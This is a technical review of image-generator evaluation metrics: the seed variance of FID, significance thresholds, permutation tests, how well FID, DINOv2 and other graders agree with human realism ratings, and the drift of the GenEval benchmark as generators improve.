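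In the main experiment, the researchers trained one SiT model 25 times with different training seeds and drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each network. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69 and averaged 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.14 among scores from the same network and 0.44 among the average scores of the 25 networks, so retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. An error bar from resampling a single network therefore leaves out the larger source of variation, however many images the network generates.

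To find out where the training variation came from, the group varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying only the noise added at each training step produced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights produced 67%, and varying only the order of the pictures produced 51%. These figures add up to more than 100% because standard deviations do not add linearly and the effects overlap. As a control, the group repeated training 24 times with identical seeds, so the only differences came from rounding on the GPU. The final weights typically differed by 5–6%, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05.

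The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 1.26% for the 25 networks. Across four model sizes and many stages of training it stayed between 0.74% and 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. Neither larger models nor longer training reliably reduced it. For the largest model, the worst seed took 2 million steps to reach the FID that the best seed reached in 1 million. If a paper trains each method only once, a speedup it reports could come entirely from a lucky seed.

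The spread also depends on classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the class label and usually reduces variety. When the researchers tuned guidance separately for every pair of training and sampling seeds, the average FID fell to 7.42 and the coefficient of variation to 0.67%. Eight of the 25 networks also moved at least five places in the ranking, so a network chosen for its FID without guidance may not be the best one with guidance.

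Switching to DINOv2 features lowered the coefficient of variation to 0.86%, but retraining still moved the score 4.8 times as much as resampling. These results come from one family of generators and one dataset, and Dufour and colleagues describe 1.3% as a calibration target for that combination, not a universal constant.

### How large a gap must be

In their abstract, Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This threshold is too low for comparing two individual training runs, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of one run's score, and both scores vary.

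If two methods are each trained once and have FIDs near 1.50, a spread of 1.3% gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.0195. The runs are independent, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 0.0195, or about 0.028, 1.8% of the score. If the methods were equally good, 95% of differences would lie within 1.96 × 0.028 ≈ 0.054 of zero. A gap under roughly 0.05, such as the one between 1.50 and 1.46, therefore does not separate the methods at the 95% level.

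This threshold is 3.6% of the score, nearly three times the 1.3% in the abstract. With a 1.3% threshold, two runs of the same method would appear to differ about 48% of the time. Dufour and colleagues advise practitioners to use 2%, which would still give a false difference about 28% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest 3–4%, in line with the calculation here.

The right threshold depends on what is being compared:

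- **Methods with tuned guidance.** With the 0.67% spread, the threshold at an FID of 1.50 falls to about 0.03.
- **Methods with several runs each.** Averaging five runs per method divides the original threshold by √5, to about 0.024.
- **Two finished networks.** For someone choosing which of two existing networks to use, training luck is already part of each network. Only the sampling variation of about 0.4% counts, which gives a threshold of about 0.02.

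All three are extrapolations, since the average FIDs in the study ranged from about 7 to 71 and nobody has shown that the same percentages hold at an FID of 1.50.

### A test that finds its own threshold

A raw FID does not show how high a score chance alone would produce. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two separate sets of 512 real ImageNet photographs and got an FID of 58.6. That score would indicate a poor generator if measured on 50,000 images, but here it came almost entirely from small-sample bias.

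A permutation test finds the range due to chance from the pictures themselves. The program pools the features of the real and generated pictures, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the score. It repeats this *B* times, for instance 499. If both sets came from the same distribution, the original split would be just another random split, and its score would seldom stand out. The p-value is

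p = (1 + number of random splits that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 499 random splits scores as high as the original, p is 1/500, or 0.002.

Chen applies the test to a new score, ZID, which measures how similar pictures are to others in their own set. If similarity is higher than chance in both sets, the sets lie in different parts of feature space. If it is higher in one set and lower in the other, one set is more tightly packed. ZID measures each set's similarity in three ways, using a ranking of neighbours, a wide Gaussian kernel and a narrow one, which gives six numbers. It combines them so that one number cannot cancel a strong signal in another. When the evidence is clear enough, a separate signed result shows whether the generated pictures vary too little or too much.

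As a check, Chen compared sets of real pictures with each other 500 times. The test wrongly reported a difference in 4.8% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

Chen then altered the features of real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and compared sets of 200. Pulling all the features 5% closer to their average simulates a slight loss of variety. ZID detected this in 97% of trials and FID in 8%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Both scores used a permutation test, so the difference comes from what they measure. When the scores were used to pick which of two sets had lost more variety, FID gave the correct answer in 27 of 100 cases and ZID in all 100.

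FID also failed on changes that left the mean and covariance intact, such as making the features lopsided or heavy-tailed. It ordered mild and severe versions correctly in 45–55% of cases, which is about chance, while ZID did so in 83–100%. FID was better at detecting missing classes. With two of the ten classes removed, it detected the loss in 93% of trials, compared with 85% for ZID.

The signed result was useful on a real generator, DiT-XL/2. Both FID and ZID were best at a guidance setting of 2, out of the 1, 2, 4 and 8 tested. FID was higher on either side of 2 but didn't distinguish the two cases, whereas ZID showed too much spread at 1 and too little at 4 and 8. A developer could use this to decide whether to raise or lower the setting.

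Like FID, ZID misses any fault that leaves the features unchanged. A low p-value is evidence that two sets of pictures differ, not that the difference matters, and with enough pictures the test can detect even a tiny flaw that changes the features. Shuffling pictures from one trained network also doesn't account for chance variation between training runs, so measuring that variation still requires training the network several times.

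### What to report with a score

To judge whether two scores are comparable, a reader needs to know the number of generated images, the reference set, the code version and the guidance setting. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives most of this in a few sentences. It names the FID library and the reference set of 1,281,167 training images, and describes how the 50,000 images were generated, with exactly 50 per class. The description would be more exact with the library's version number.

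The score also needs an error bar and the number of training and sampling seeds used to compute it. An error of ±0.02 over ten sampling seeds measures only how much the score varies between sets of images from one trained network, while the same error over five training runs includes the variation between networks trained with the same method.

In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026) tested a new way of encoding training images by training generators with three seeds per method. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the new encoding lowered the average FID from 6.90 to 5.77. Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, gave p = 0.003. After 300 passes, the new method still had the better score against training images, 5.21 versus 5.92, but p rose to 0.079. Against validation images, with the same guidance setting for both methods, the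 new method scored 6.09 and the old one 6.03. Reporting only the scores against training images would have hidden the loss of the advantage against validation images.

A precise, fully documented score may still measure the wrong thing. Chen started with 512 pictures of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of ImageNet photographs. The pictures still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, far better than the 58.6 of real photographs. ZID did rate the noise as much further from the reference set than the photographs, at 17.2 against 0.86. FID also ranked noise above real photographs in the same experiment on CIFAR-10, at 31.1 against 76.0.

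## Checking distribution scores against human ratings

Researchers test whether a distribution score tracks realism by collecting human ratings of many generators and checking whether the scores rank the generators the same way. How well the two rankings agree depends heavily on the feature extractor and usually less on the distance formula.

### Two ways of asking people

In a real-or-fake test, people judge one picture at a time as real or generated. Stein and colleagues based their version on the HYPE test of Zhou and colleagues. Each participant saw pictures from one generator mixed with pictures from its training set. After 40 practice pictures, they judged 200 more with no time limit, knowing that exactly half were real. They learned the correct answer after each response. This feedback could improve participants' accuracy during the test, but in preliminary trials the error rates in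 the first and second halves did not differ significantly. At least 25 people took the test for each generator.

Half of the human error rate comes from the real pictures, and people grow more suspicious of these as generators improve. Participants misjudged 14.5% of real ImageNet pictures when the fakes came from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and 32.9% when they came from a strong diffusion model, although the real pictures came from the same pool of 2,000. The error rate therefore measures how well people can tell real pictures from generated ones, which differs slightly from how often a generated picture passes for real.

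In a pairwise preference test, raters see two generated pictures side by side and choose the one that looks better. Jayasumana and colleagues used this test to compare two versions of Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines each picture in steps. One version ran all the steps and the other stopped early. Both started from the same random seeds, so the two pictures in a pair had much the same content. Three raters judged each of 1,633 pairs and preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened version 6.9% of the time. FID, where lower is better, was 18.42 for the shortened version and 21.40 for the full one, while CMMD was better for the full version. FID clearly contradicted the human ratings here, but one comparison between two versions of one generator can't show how often FID goes wrong.

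Pairwise tests are good at finding small differences because raters see both pictures at once. But they don't measure how real either picture looks, and the number of tests grows quickly as generators are added. Comparing 11 generators takes 55 pairwise tests but only 11 real-or-fake tests, and a twelfth generator would add 11 pairwise tests but only one real-or-fake test.

Neither method measures diversity. Stein and colleagues tested the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 with its usual guidance and with much stronger guidance, which reduces variety. The error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, so the less varied version was better by this measure. People also can't tell when a generator has copied its training data, so a program that replayed training photographs would reach an error rate of about 50%, the best possible result.

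### The 2023 study of 41 generators

Stein and colleagues ran the real-or-fake test on 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ (portraits) and eight on LSUN Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms). They then compared the error rates from the 207,000 responses with 17 existing metrics, many of which they calculated with several extractors. The table lists the ImageNet generators in order of FID.

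| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| MaskGIT | transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
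| ADM | diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL has the second-best FID and the lowest human error rate. LDM has a clearly worse FID, yet people misjudged pictures twice as often in its test as in StyleGAN-XL's. Each of the six diffusion models has a higher error rate than any of the five other generators, and FID does not reflect this order. The bedroom generators show the same pattern. Projected GAN has an FID of 2.23 and an error rate of 14.2%, while the diffusion model iDDPM has an FID of 4.54 and an error rate of 29.7%.

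Images from diffusion models were significantly more realistic than those from every other type of model on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom. On FFHQ they were about as realistic as images from GANs, but the study included only one diffusion model for that dataset.

For every generator except the strongly guided DiT, the team used the checkpoint and settings with the lowest published FID. The study therefore compares generators that their developers had already tuned for FID, and may understate how well FID separates a badly tuned version of a generator from a well-tuned one.

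### Whether diversity or rarity explains the gap

FID penalises a lack of variety and the human error rate doesn't, so GANs might have better FIDs because their images are more varied. To check this, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different pictures a set effectively contains. A hundred copies of one picture score 1, and a hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100. With DINOv2 features, 100 real pictures of one ImageNet class scored 15.9 on average. DiT-XL/2 scored 14.2 with normal guidance and 5.6 with strong guidance.

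GigaGAN's images varied much less within each class than those of most diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than all but one of them. Greater variety therefore can't explain its high ranking on FID.

The Vendi score also has problems. The study computed it separately for each class because this version correctly rated the strongly guided DiT as less varied. When computed over all classes at once with Inception features, the score was higher for strong guidance (129.9) than for normal guidance (89.0), wrongly indicating more variety. The main analysis also relied on DINOv2, the extractor that the study recommends.

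Other measures of diversity can mislead in a similar way. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) examined scores that count how many real pictures have a generated picture nearby in feature space. With many features, a few points called hubs become near neighbours of many others, even when the pictures have little in common. On DINOv2 features, stronger guidance seemed to make DiT-XL/2 cover more of the real pictures. After Salvy et al. corrected the distances for hubs, coverage fell with stronger guidance, as one would expect.

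Another objection is that people may mistake unusual pictures for fakes, which would lower the error rates of more varied generators. Stein and colleagues tested this on the real pictures, each judged by about 13 people. They correlated the share of "fake" answers a picture received with a rarity score based on its distances from its neighbours. The correlations were within 0.04 of zero on ImageNet and FFHQ and about 0.1 on LSUN Bedroom. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.28 with Inception features and 0.06 with DINOv2.

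The team traced the bedroom and CIFAR-10 correlations to a small number of computer-rendered scenes and poor-quality pictures in the training sets. Without the 6% of pictures that people most often called fake, the bedroom correlations fell below 0.05, though the Inception correlation for CIFAR-10 was still 0.22. The rarity score is also undefined for pictures too far from all the others, so the test left out 7% to 30% of pictures. It is good evidence about moderately unusual pictures but hardly covers the strangest ones.

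### How to calculate agreement

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If *x* is a generator's distance score, *y* is its human error rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all generators, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A good distance score is low for generators with high error rates, so the ideal correlation is −1. Across the 11 ImageNet generators in the table, the correlation is +0.37, which has the wrong sign.

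That figure depends almost entirely on the strongly guided DiT, which has the highest error rate and the worst FID. Its poor FID is justified, because its images lack variety. Without that model, the correlation is −0.03, so it is fairer to describe FID on ImageNet as unrelated to the error rate than as related to it in the wrong direction.

A more practical measure for choosing between two generators is how often the better score goes to the one that people find more realistic. The 11 generators form 55 pairs, and FID matches people's preference on 25 of them, or 45%. Without the strongly guided DiT, it matches on 25 of 45, or 56%, little better than chance. Kendall's τ, another common measure, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

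A correlation computed from only a few generators is uncertain. The standard method converts *r* to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for *n* generators. For a correlation of 0.76 and 11 generators, z is 0.996 and its standard error is 0.354. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.303 to 1.689, which converts back to correlations of 0.29 to 0.93, so the score could be weakly or very closely related to human judgement.

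More raters would do little to reduce this uncertainty. On ImageNet, the standard errors of the human error rates are around 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between generators. Given this much rating noise, a perfect score would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the human ratings. Adding generators would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 50 generators, it would still run from 0.61 to 0.86. The formula also treats the generators as independent, but three of the 11 are versions of ADM and two are versions of DiT, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

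### Four graders compared

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a score based on saliency maps, tabulates correlations between existing scores and the error rates from the 2023 study. The first three columns of correlations below use the Fréchet distance with different extractors. The last column applies the interval formula to DINOv2.

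| Dataset | Generators | DINOv2 | SimCLRv2 | Inception-v3 | CMMD | 95% interval, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.99 to −0.93 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.76 | +0.52 | +0.37 | −0.67 | −0.93 to −0.29 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 8 | −0.93 | −0.54 | −0.15 | −0.98 | −0.99 to −0.65 |
| FFHQ | 9 | −0.50 | +0.19 | −0.61 | −0.20 | −0.87 to +0.25 |

DINOv2 and CMMD scores agree with human ratings on three of the four datasets. Inception scores do so only on CIFAR-10, where they are nearly as good as DINOv2's. Even without the five very poor CIFAR-10 generators, which have FIDs above 17, the correlation with human ratings among the other eight is still −0.87.

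On FFHQ, none of the four correlations is statistically significant. Inception's −0.61 looks best, but it depends on one variational autoencoder, an older type of generator, with an FID of 34.9 and an error rate of 8.8%. Without it, the correlation is −0.24. The Inception result for bedrooms depends just as much on one generator. Ristori and colleagues list only seven bedroom generators, but the reported correlation of −0.15 is close to the original study's value for all eight. Without the eighth, a consistency model with the worst FID of the group, the correlation is about +0.3. Inception's scores are not reliably related to human judgement on any of the three high-resolution datasets.

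SimCLRv2 shows that training without labels is not enough to make a good extractor. It learns to give similar features to heavily altered versions of the same picture, so it may ignore changes that people notice. Stein and colleagues also compared the extractors with people's choices of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. SimCLRv2 matched these choices least often, while MAE and the similar data2vec matched them most often.

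Agreement with human ratings also depends on model size. The smallest DINOv2 model agreed less well with people than the three larger ones, and small CLIP models did much worse than large ones. The second-largest DINOv2 model, ViT-L/14, ranked generators much like the largest but took about 15 minutes instead of 85 to process 50,000 images on the team's graphics card. The term "DINOv2 features" therefore doesn't fully describe a grader unless the model size is given.

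Changing the distance formula usually had less effect. With DINOv2 features, the cubic kernel used in KID gave correlations within 0.03 of the Fréchet distance on all four datasets. But a Gaussian kernel with σ set to 10 improved the correlation on FFHQ from −0.50 to −0.79 and weakened it on ImageNet from −0.76 to −0.46. Jayasumana and colleagues had chosen that σ for CLIP, so it may not suit DINOv2. With so few generators, chance could also explain much of the change.

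Correlation with the human error rate is also not enough reason to choose an extractor, because the error rate ignores diversity. A score that ignored diversity too could do very well on this test. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 responds to diversity, giving the strongly guided DiT a worse score than the normal one, but puts more weight on realism. Even scores designed to measure diversity can follow realism instead. With DINOv2 features, recall, which counts how many real pictures lie close to generated ones, had a correlation of +0.98 with the human error rate on LSUN Bedroom.

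### Seat belts, bow ties and simple scenes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave the best-known explanation for why FID disagrees with people. They mapped which parts of a picture affect the score, starting from the 8 × 8 grid that Inception-v3 computes for each of its 2,048 features before averaging. For each feature, they calculated how strongly a small change in each cell would alter the FID of the whole set. They then added the grids together, giving more weight to features with more influence, and enlarged the result to the size of the picture to make a heatmap.

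In heatmaps of generated portraits, the brightest areas were usually outside the face, on the object that Inception-v3 had recognised, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard (a square academic cap). Averaged over 50,000 portraits, the heatmaps still showed that FID was more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face. Cats, unlike faces, have several ImageNet classes, and on cat pictures FID was much more sensitive to the animals, though objects such as washbasins still had an effect. In a resampling experiment, the group also lowered FID just by choosing which generated pictures to keep. This is stronger evidence that ImageNet classes matter than the heatmaps alone.

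FID also differs from human ratings on ImageNet, the dataset Inception-v3 was trained on, so the missing face class can't be the whole explanation. Stein and colleagues found this focus on a single object even there. A newer classifier trained on about 22,000 classes had the same weakness, so adding more classes does not seem to solve it.

A sensible heatmap doesn't guarantee that a score will agree with human ratings. DINOv2 had the more balanced heatmaps, yet its correlation with human ratings on FFHQ was not significant. The heatmaps show where a change to an image would affect the score, but not whether the score would move in the direction people expect.

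Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, looked for the cause in feature space. If T(x) is the generated partner that the Fréchet distance assigns to a real feature vector *x*, the contribution of one direction *w* is the average squared gap between partners along it:

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

The contributions from a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the full distance. Lee and Kim applied this to images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO photographs as the reference. The FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it, or about 3.5 points. The next two directions accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

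To interpret the main direction, they used CLIP to sort COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness and crowd density, and checked which concepts aligned with that direction. Simplicity of composition matched best. The generated pictures tended to show one clear subject, with less clutter than COCO photographs. The concepts reconstructed the direction well but not perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.74.

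This helps to explain why Stable Diffusion's FID against COCO gets worse when it takes more steps per picture, even though its ImageReward score improves. Between 15 and 50 steps, two-thirds of the FID increase lay along the simplicity direction. ImageReward is a model, so the experiment includes no new human ratings, but a similar shift may have contributed to the contradiction that Jayasumana and colleagues found with Muse.

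If so, part of the disagreement comes from a real difference between the image sets, not an error in the features. The generated pictures are simpler than COCO photographs, which a distribution score should register but raters comparing two pictures for quality have no reason to consider. A better extractor wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, and in DINOv2 features the simplicity direction again accounted for the largest share of the distance, at 14%. Choosing a reference set that matches the kind of pictures a generator is supposed to make could reduce the disagreement.

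### Faces and medical scans

FID can follow human judgement well in narrow comparisons, such as between versions of one model. In *Beyond FID* (2026), Nierula, Melnik and colleagues trained one face GAN and saved 24 versions of it, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty people judged 720 generated faces, 30 from each version, and 720 photographs, each shown for 350 milliseconds. In general, the lower a version's FID, the more often people took its faces for real.

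The trend is clear, but the regression behind it assigned real photographs an FID of 0, so it partly measures the gap between photographs and generated faces. It also comes from a single GAN, whereas the 2023 study found that FID failed across different families of generators. The newer study is more relevant to a team deciding which checkpoint of one face GAN to keep. Its finding may not hold for every choice within one generator, because FID worsened as image quality improved when the number of sampling steps changed in Muse and Stable Diffusion.

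Nierula and colleagues also looked at faces on which FID and people disagreed. Badly drawn glasses and odd skin texture made faces from low-FID versions look fake, while well-drawn glasses helped some faces from high-FID versions look real. The evidence is thin for the group's claim that these are systematic blind spots, because each face had only the FID of the version that produced it, and a good version can still produce a bad face. Showing that Inception features miss faulty glasses would require comparing otherwise similar sets of faces with and without the fault.

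The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed more on the poorer versions and were quicker to identify those faces as fake. The average over many raters can still be stable, but one person's judgment of one face from a better version is weak evidence.

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractors trained on medical images grade generated scans better than extractors trained on ImageNet, whose photographs look very different from scans. They used 16 GANs trained on chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI scans or heart MRI scans. They calculated the Fréchet distance with seven extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

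For the chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked the four generators in the same order as three radiologists did. For the liver scans, five medical specialists mistook 34% of one generator's pictures for real ones, compared with 10–24% for the other three. All seven ImageNet extractors ranked that generator first, but three of the four RadImageNet extractors ranked it last. The RadImageNet result is surprising because that dataset contains around 300,000 CT scans. The researchers suggest this may be because networks trained to detect disease focus on small areas and give too little weight to the rest of the scan.

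Each specialist in this study saw ten generated pictures per generator, so each generator received only 50 judgements of its pictures, compared with at least 2,500 in the study by Stein and colleagues. Woodland and colleagues call the correlation between human ratings and one ImageNet-trained extractor, SwAV, significant, but its p-value of 0.064 misses their own threshold of 0.05. The correlation was 0.475, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.79. SwAV also did relatively poorly in the 2023 study of ordinary photographs. The medical results are a good reason to test a specialised extractor before trusting it, but they don't establish which general extractor is best.

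Agreement between extractors is no substitute for a comparison with human ratings. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 versions of retinal image generators with seven metrics, one of which used an extractor trained on retinal images. The metrics mostly ranked the versions alike, with a Kendall's τ above 0.7 in 78% of comparisons. But these rankings did not match how much the generated images helped when added to the training data of programs that detect glaucoma or outline layers of the retina. The study collected no human ratings, so it can't show whether the metrics tracked realism. For a team that generates scans as training data, usefulness in training matters more than realism.

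### What the ratings leave out

All the correlations in the table of four graders use the ratings collected for the 2023 study. The generators in that study date from 2023 or earlier, produced images of at most 256 × 256 pixels, and were trained only on the dataset they were tested on. None took a text prompt. The ratings therefore can't show how well a score handles long captions, written words or the small faults of current generators.

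Researchers still rely on fixed extractors for new benchmarks. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 100 million captioned pictures for training and testing text-to-image generators. Its main score is the Fréchet distance with DINOv2, and it cites the 2023 study as evidence that this score agrees with people better than FID does. It also shows that, although several ImageNet generators have matched real photographs on FID, none has yet done so on this score. The score can therefore still register improvement, but this doesn't show that people would see the same improvement.

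Evidence for newer extractors is scarce. Salvy and colleagues tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but reused the same generators and ratings from 2023. They examined scores that count how many generated pictures fall close to real ones, so the results don't carry over directly to the Fréchet distance. Correcting for hubs improved agreement with human ratings on three datasets, more so for DINOv3 than for DINOv2. On FFHQ, neither extractor gave a significant correlation. Even an indirect check like this is hard to find for SigLIP2, one of the six extractors in FDr6. Nierula and colleagues collected new ratings for their face study, but they tested only Inception features on a single GAN.

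## Checking whether agreement lasts as image generators improve

Comparing a grader's scores with human ratings shows how well the grader works on the pictures compared, but the agreement can fade as image generators change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem benchmark drift and studies it in GenEval, one of the most widely used tests of text-to-image generators.

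One reason agreement falls is that newer generators can draw objects in ways the detector didn't see in training. In COCO photographs, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. A detector trained on these photographs found the table in a picture by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022. It labelled a dining table drawn by Bagel, a generator from 2025, as a bench, so GenEval marked the picture as incorrect.

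Agreement can also drift because the mix of remaining faults changes. Suppose 40% of an early generator's pictures have a fault that the grader detects, such as a missing object, and another 10% have a fault that it misses, such as an extra finger. The grader catches 40 of every 50 faulty pictures, or 80%. If developers then cut the detectable faults to 2% of pictures and the others stay at 10%, the grader catches only 2 of every 12 faulty pictures, or 17%. This is likely, because developers who tune a generator by its score have no reason to fix faults that don't lower the score.

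### ImageNet generators that beat real photographs

Real validation photographs from ImageNet have an FID of 1.68. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, 12 of the 22 published generator set-ups scored lower, and nearly all of those 12 are from 2025 or 2026.

A generator can get a lower FID than these photographs because FID measures distance from the training set, which does not include them. Small-sample bias explains only about 0.6 of the photographs' score, so their features probably differ slightly from those of the training set. The generator learns from the training set, so it is not trained to reproduce this difference. Its developers can also choose the guidance setting with the lowest FID.

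A correctly calculated score can therefore fall below 1.68 even if every picture has visible flaws. The table compares the FID of some of these generators with their FDr6, the average distance ratio over six extractors.

| Pictures | FID | Ratio, Inception-v3 | Ratio, DINOv2 | Ratio, SigLIP2 | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.61 | 3.29 | 6.60 | 3.57 |
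| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 3.79 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 0.70 | 2.44 | 5.04 | 3.04 |
| DDT-XL | 1.26 | 0.75 | 4.26 | 10.16 | 5.70 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 0.85 | 3.76 | 8.47 | 4.57 |
| Drift-L, pixel version | 1.43 | 0.85 | 6.33 | 22.13 | 10.51 |
| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 1.25 | 3.57 | 9.12 | 5.01 |

None of the 22 set-ups has an FDr6 below 3. LightningDiT and Drift-L have almost the same FID, but Drift-L's FDr6 is more than twice as high. PixNerd-XL has a worse FID than either of them but a much better FDr6 than Drift-L. Drift-L has a ratio of 0.73 under ConvNeXt-v2, which, like the extractor used for FID, learned from ImageNet labels. Under both of these extractors, Drift-L's images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. Under the two extractors that learned from captions, they are more than 20 times as far from it as real photographs.

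FDr6 may favour some of these generators for reasons unrelated to how their images look. RAE-XL, REPA-E, DDT-XL and LightningDiT all learned partly from the features of another pretrained network, which could lower their distances under similar extractors.

Yang and colleagues also had 17 participants compare pairs of 3 × 3 image grids. The participants cast 2,929 votes, each for the grid with higher visual fidelity or for a tie. Some pairs put images from one of three generators beside real photographs of the same class. Even the most successful of the three generators lost to the photographs, although its FID of 0.77 was less than half of theirs. The group had trained it directly on feature distances, so its FID is unusually low for its quality. Its FDr6 was 1.89, and a value above 1 correctly rates it worse than the photographs. The comparison covered only three generators, so it can't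 show whether FDr6 ranks the others as people would.

In the 2023 study by Stein and colleagues, FID was already unrelated to the human error rate on ImageNet, so ImageNet doesn't clearly show agreement being lost as generators improve. But the best generator in that study had an FID of 2.80, so FID still ranked real photographs ahead of every generator, which it no longer does.

### GenEval's growing gap

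GenEval checks each picture with an object detector and CLIP. At its release in 2023, its verdict matched human judgement on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The pictures came from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and from a search through a large collection of web images.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of them also made a second set from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, a common way to improve results. Three annotators judged every picture, giving 23,226 annotations. They judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so an accurate picture with malformed objects could still count as a match. All three agreed on the label in 85.1% of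 cases.

The table gives the results for the original prompts. The gap is the human score minus the GenEval score, in percentage points. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap if 17% of verdicts were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
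| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

The gap grew from about 3 points for the two oldest generators to 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That error is several times larger than the 2–3 point gains on GenEval that papers on new generators often report.

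Kamath and colleagues attribute the growth to the changing look of generated pictures. But the gap would have grown even if the detector had been equally accurate on every generator. Suppose GenEval always fails 17% of correct pictures and passes 17% of incorrect ones, in line with its original 83% agreement. If a share *p* of a generator's pictures is correct, then

gap = 0.17 × *p* − 0.17 × (1 − *p*) = 0.17 × (2*p* − 1)

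Fewer than half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures are correct, and the incorrect pictures that pass nearly offset the correct ones that fail. Gemini produces hardly any incorrect pictures that could pass by mistake, so the correct ones that fail lower its score with almost nothing to offset them. This rule gives a gap of 14.7 points for Gemini, fairly close to the measured 17.7, but it overestimates the gaps for Bagel and Qwen-Image.

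Much of the drift in GenEval's scores may therefore come from an error rate that was there from the start. The original validation could not reveal it because wrong passes and wrong failures cancelled out in the average. Distinguishing this from a detector that is getting worse would require counting the two kinds of error separately for each generator.

GenEval's error rate must differ between generators, because an equal rate would leave them in the correct order. GenEval puts Gemini 6 points below Qwen-Image, while people rated the two about equally. To produce the 17.7-point gap between Gemini's human and GenEval scores, it must have failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures, whereas 12% would be enough to explain Qwen-Image's gap. This difference fits the dining-table example, where whether the detector recognises a correct picture depends on the picture's style.

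GenEval still ranks 25 of the 28 possible pairs of generators in the same order as people do. Two of the three exceptions involve Gemini, which GenEval places below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, so the errors matter most to someone choosing among the strongest generators. The human scores also leave little difference to detect on the longer prompts, where people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini.

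### An audit with a model as referee

In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) rechecked more recent pictures that GenEval had failed. Their system, also called EPIC, generates and edits a picture until a set of automatic tools confirms each requirement in the prompt. GenEval failed 227 of the final pictures, but GPT-5.5 marked 190 of these (84%) as satisfying the prompt, including all 19 that only had to show one or two objects. GPT-5.5 agreed with GenEval more often on colours, where it accepted 29 of the 41 failed pictures.

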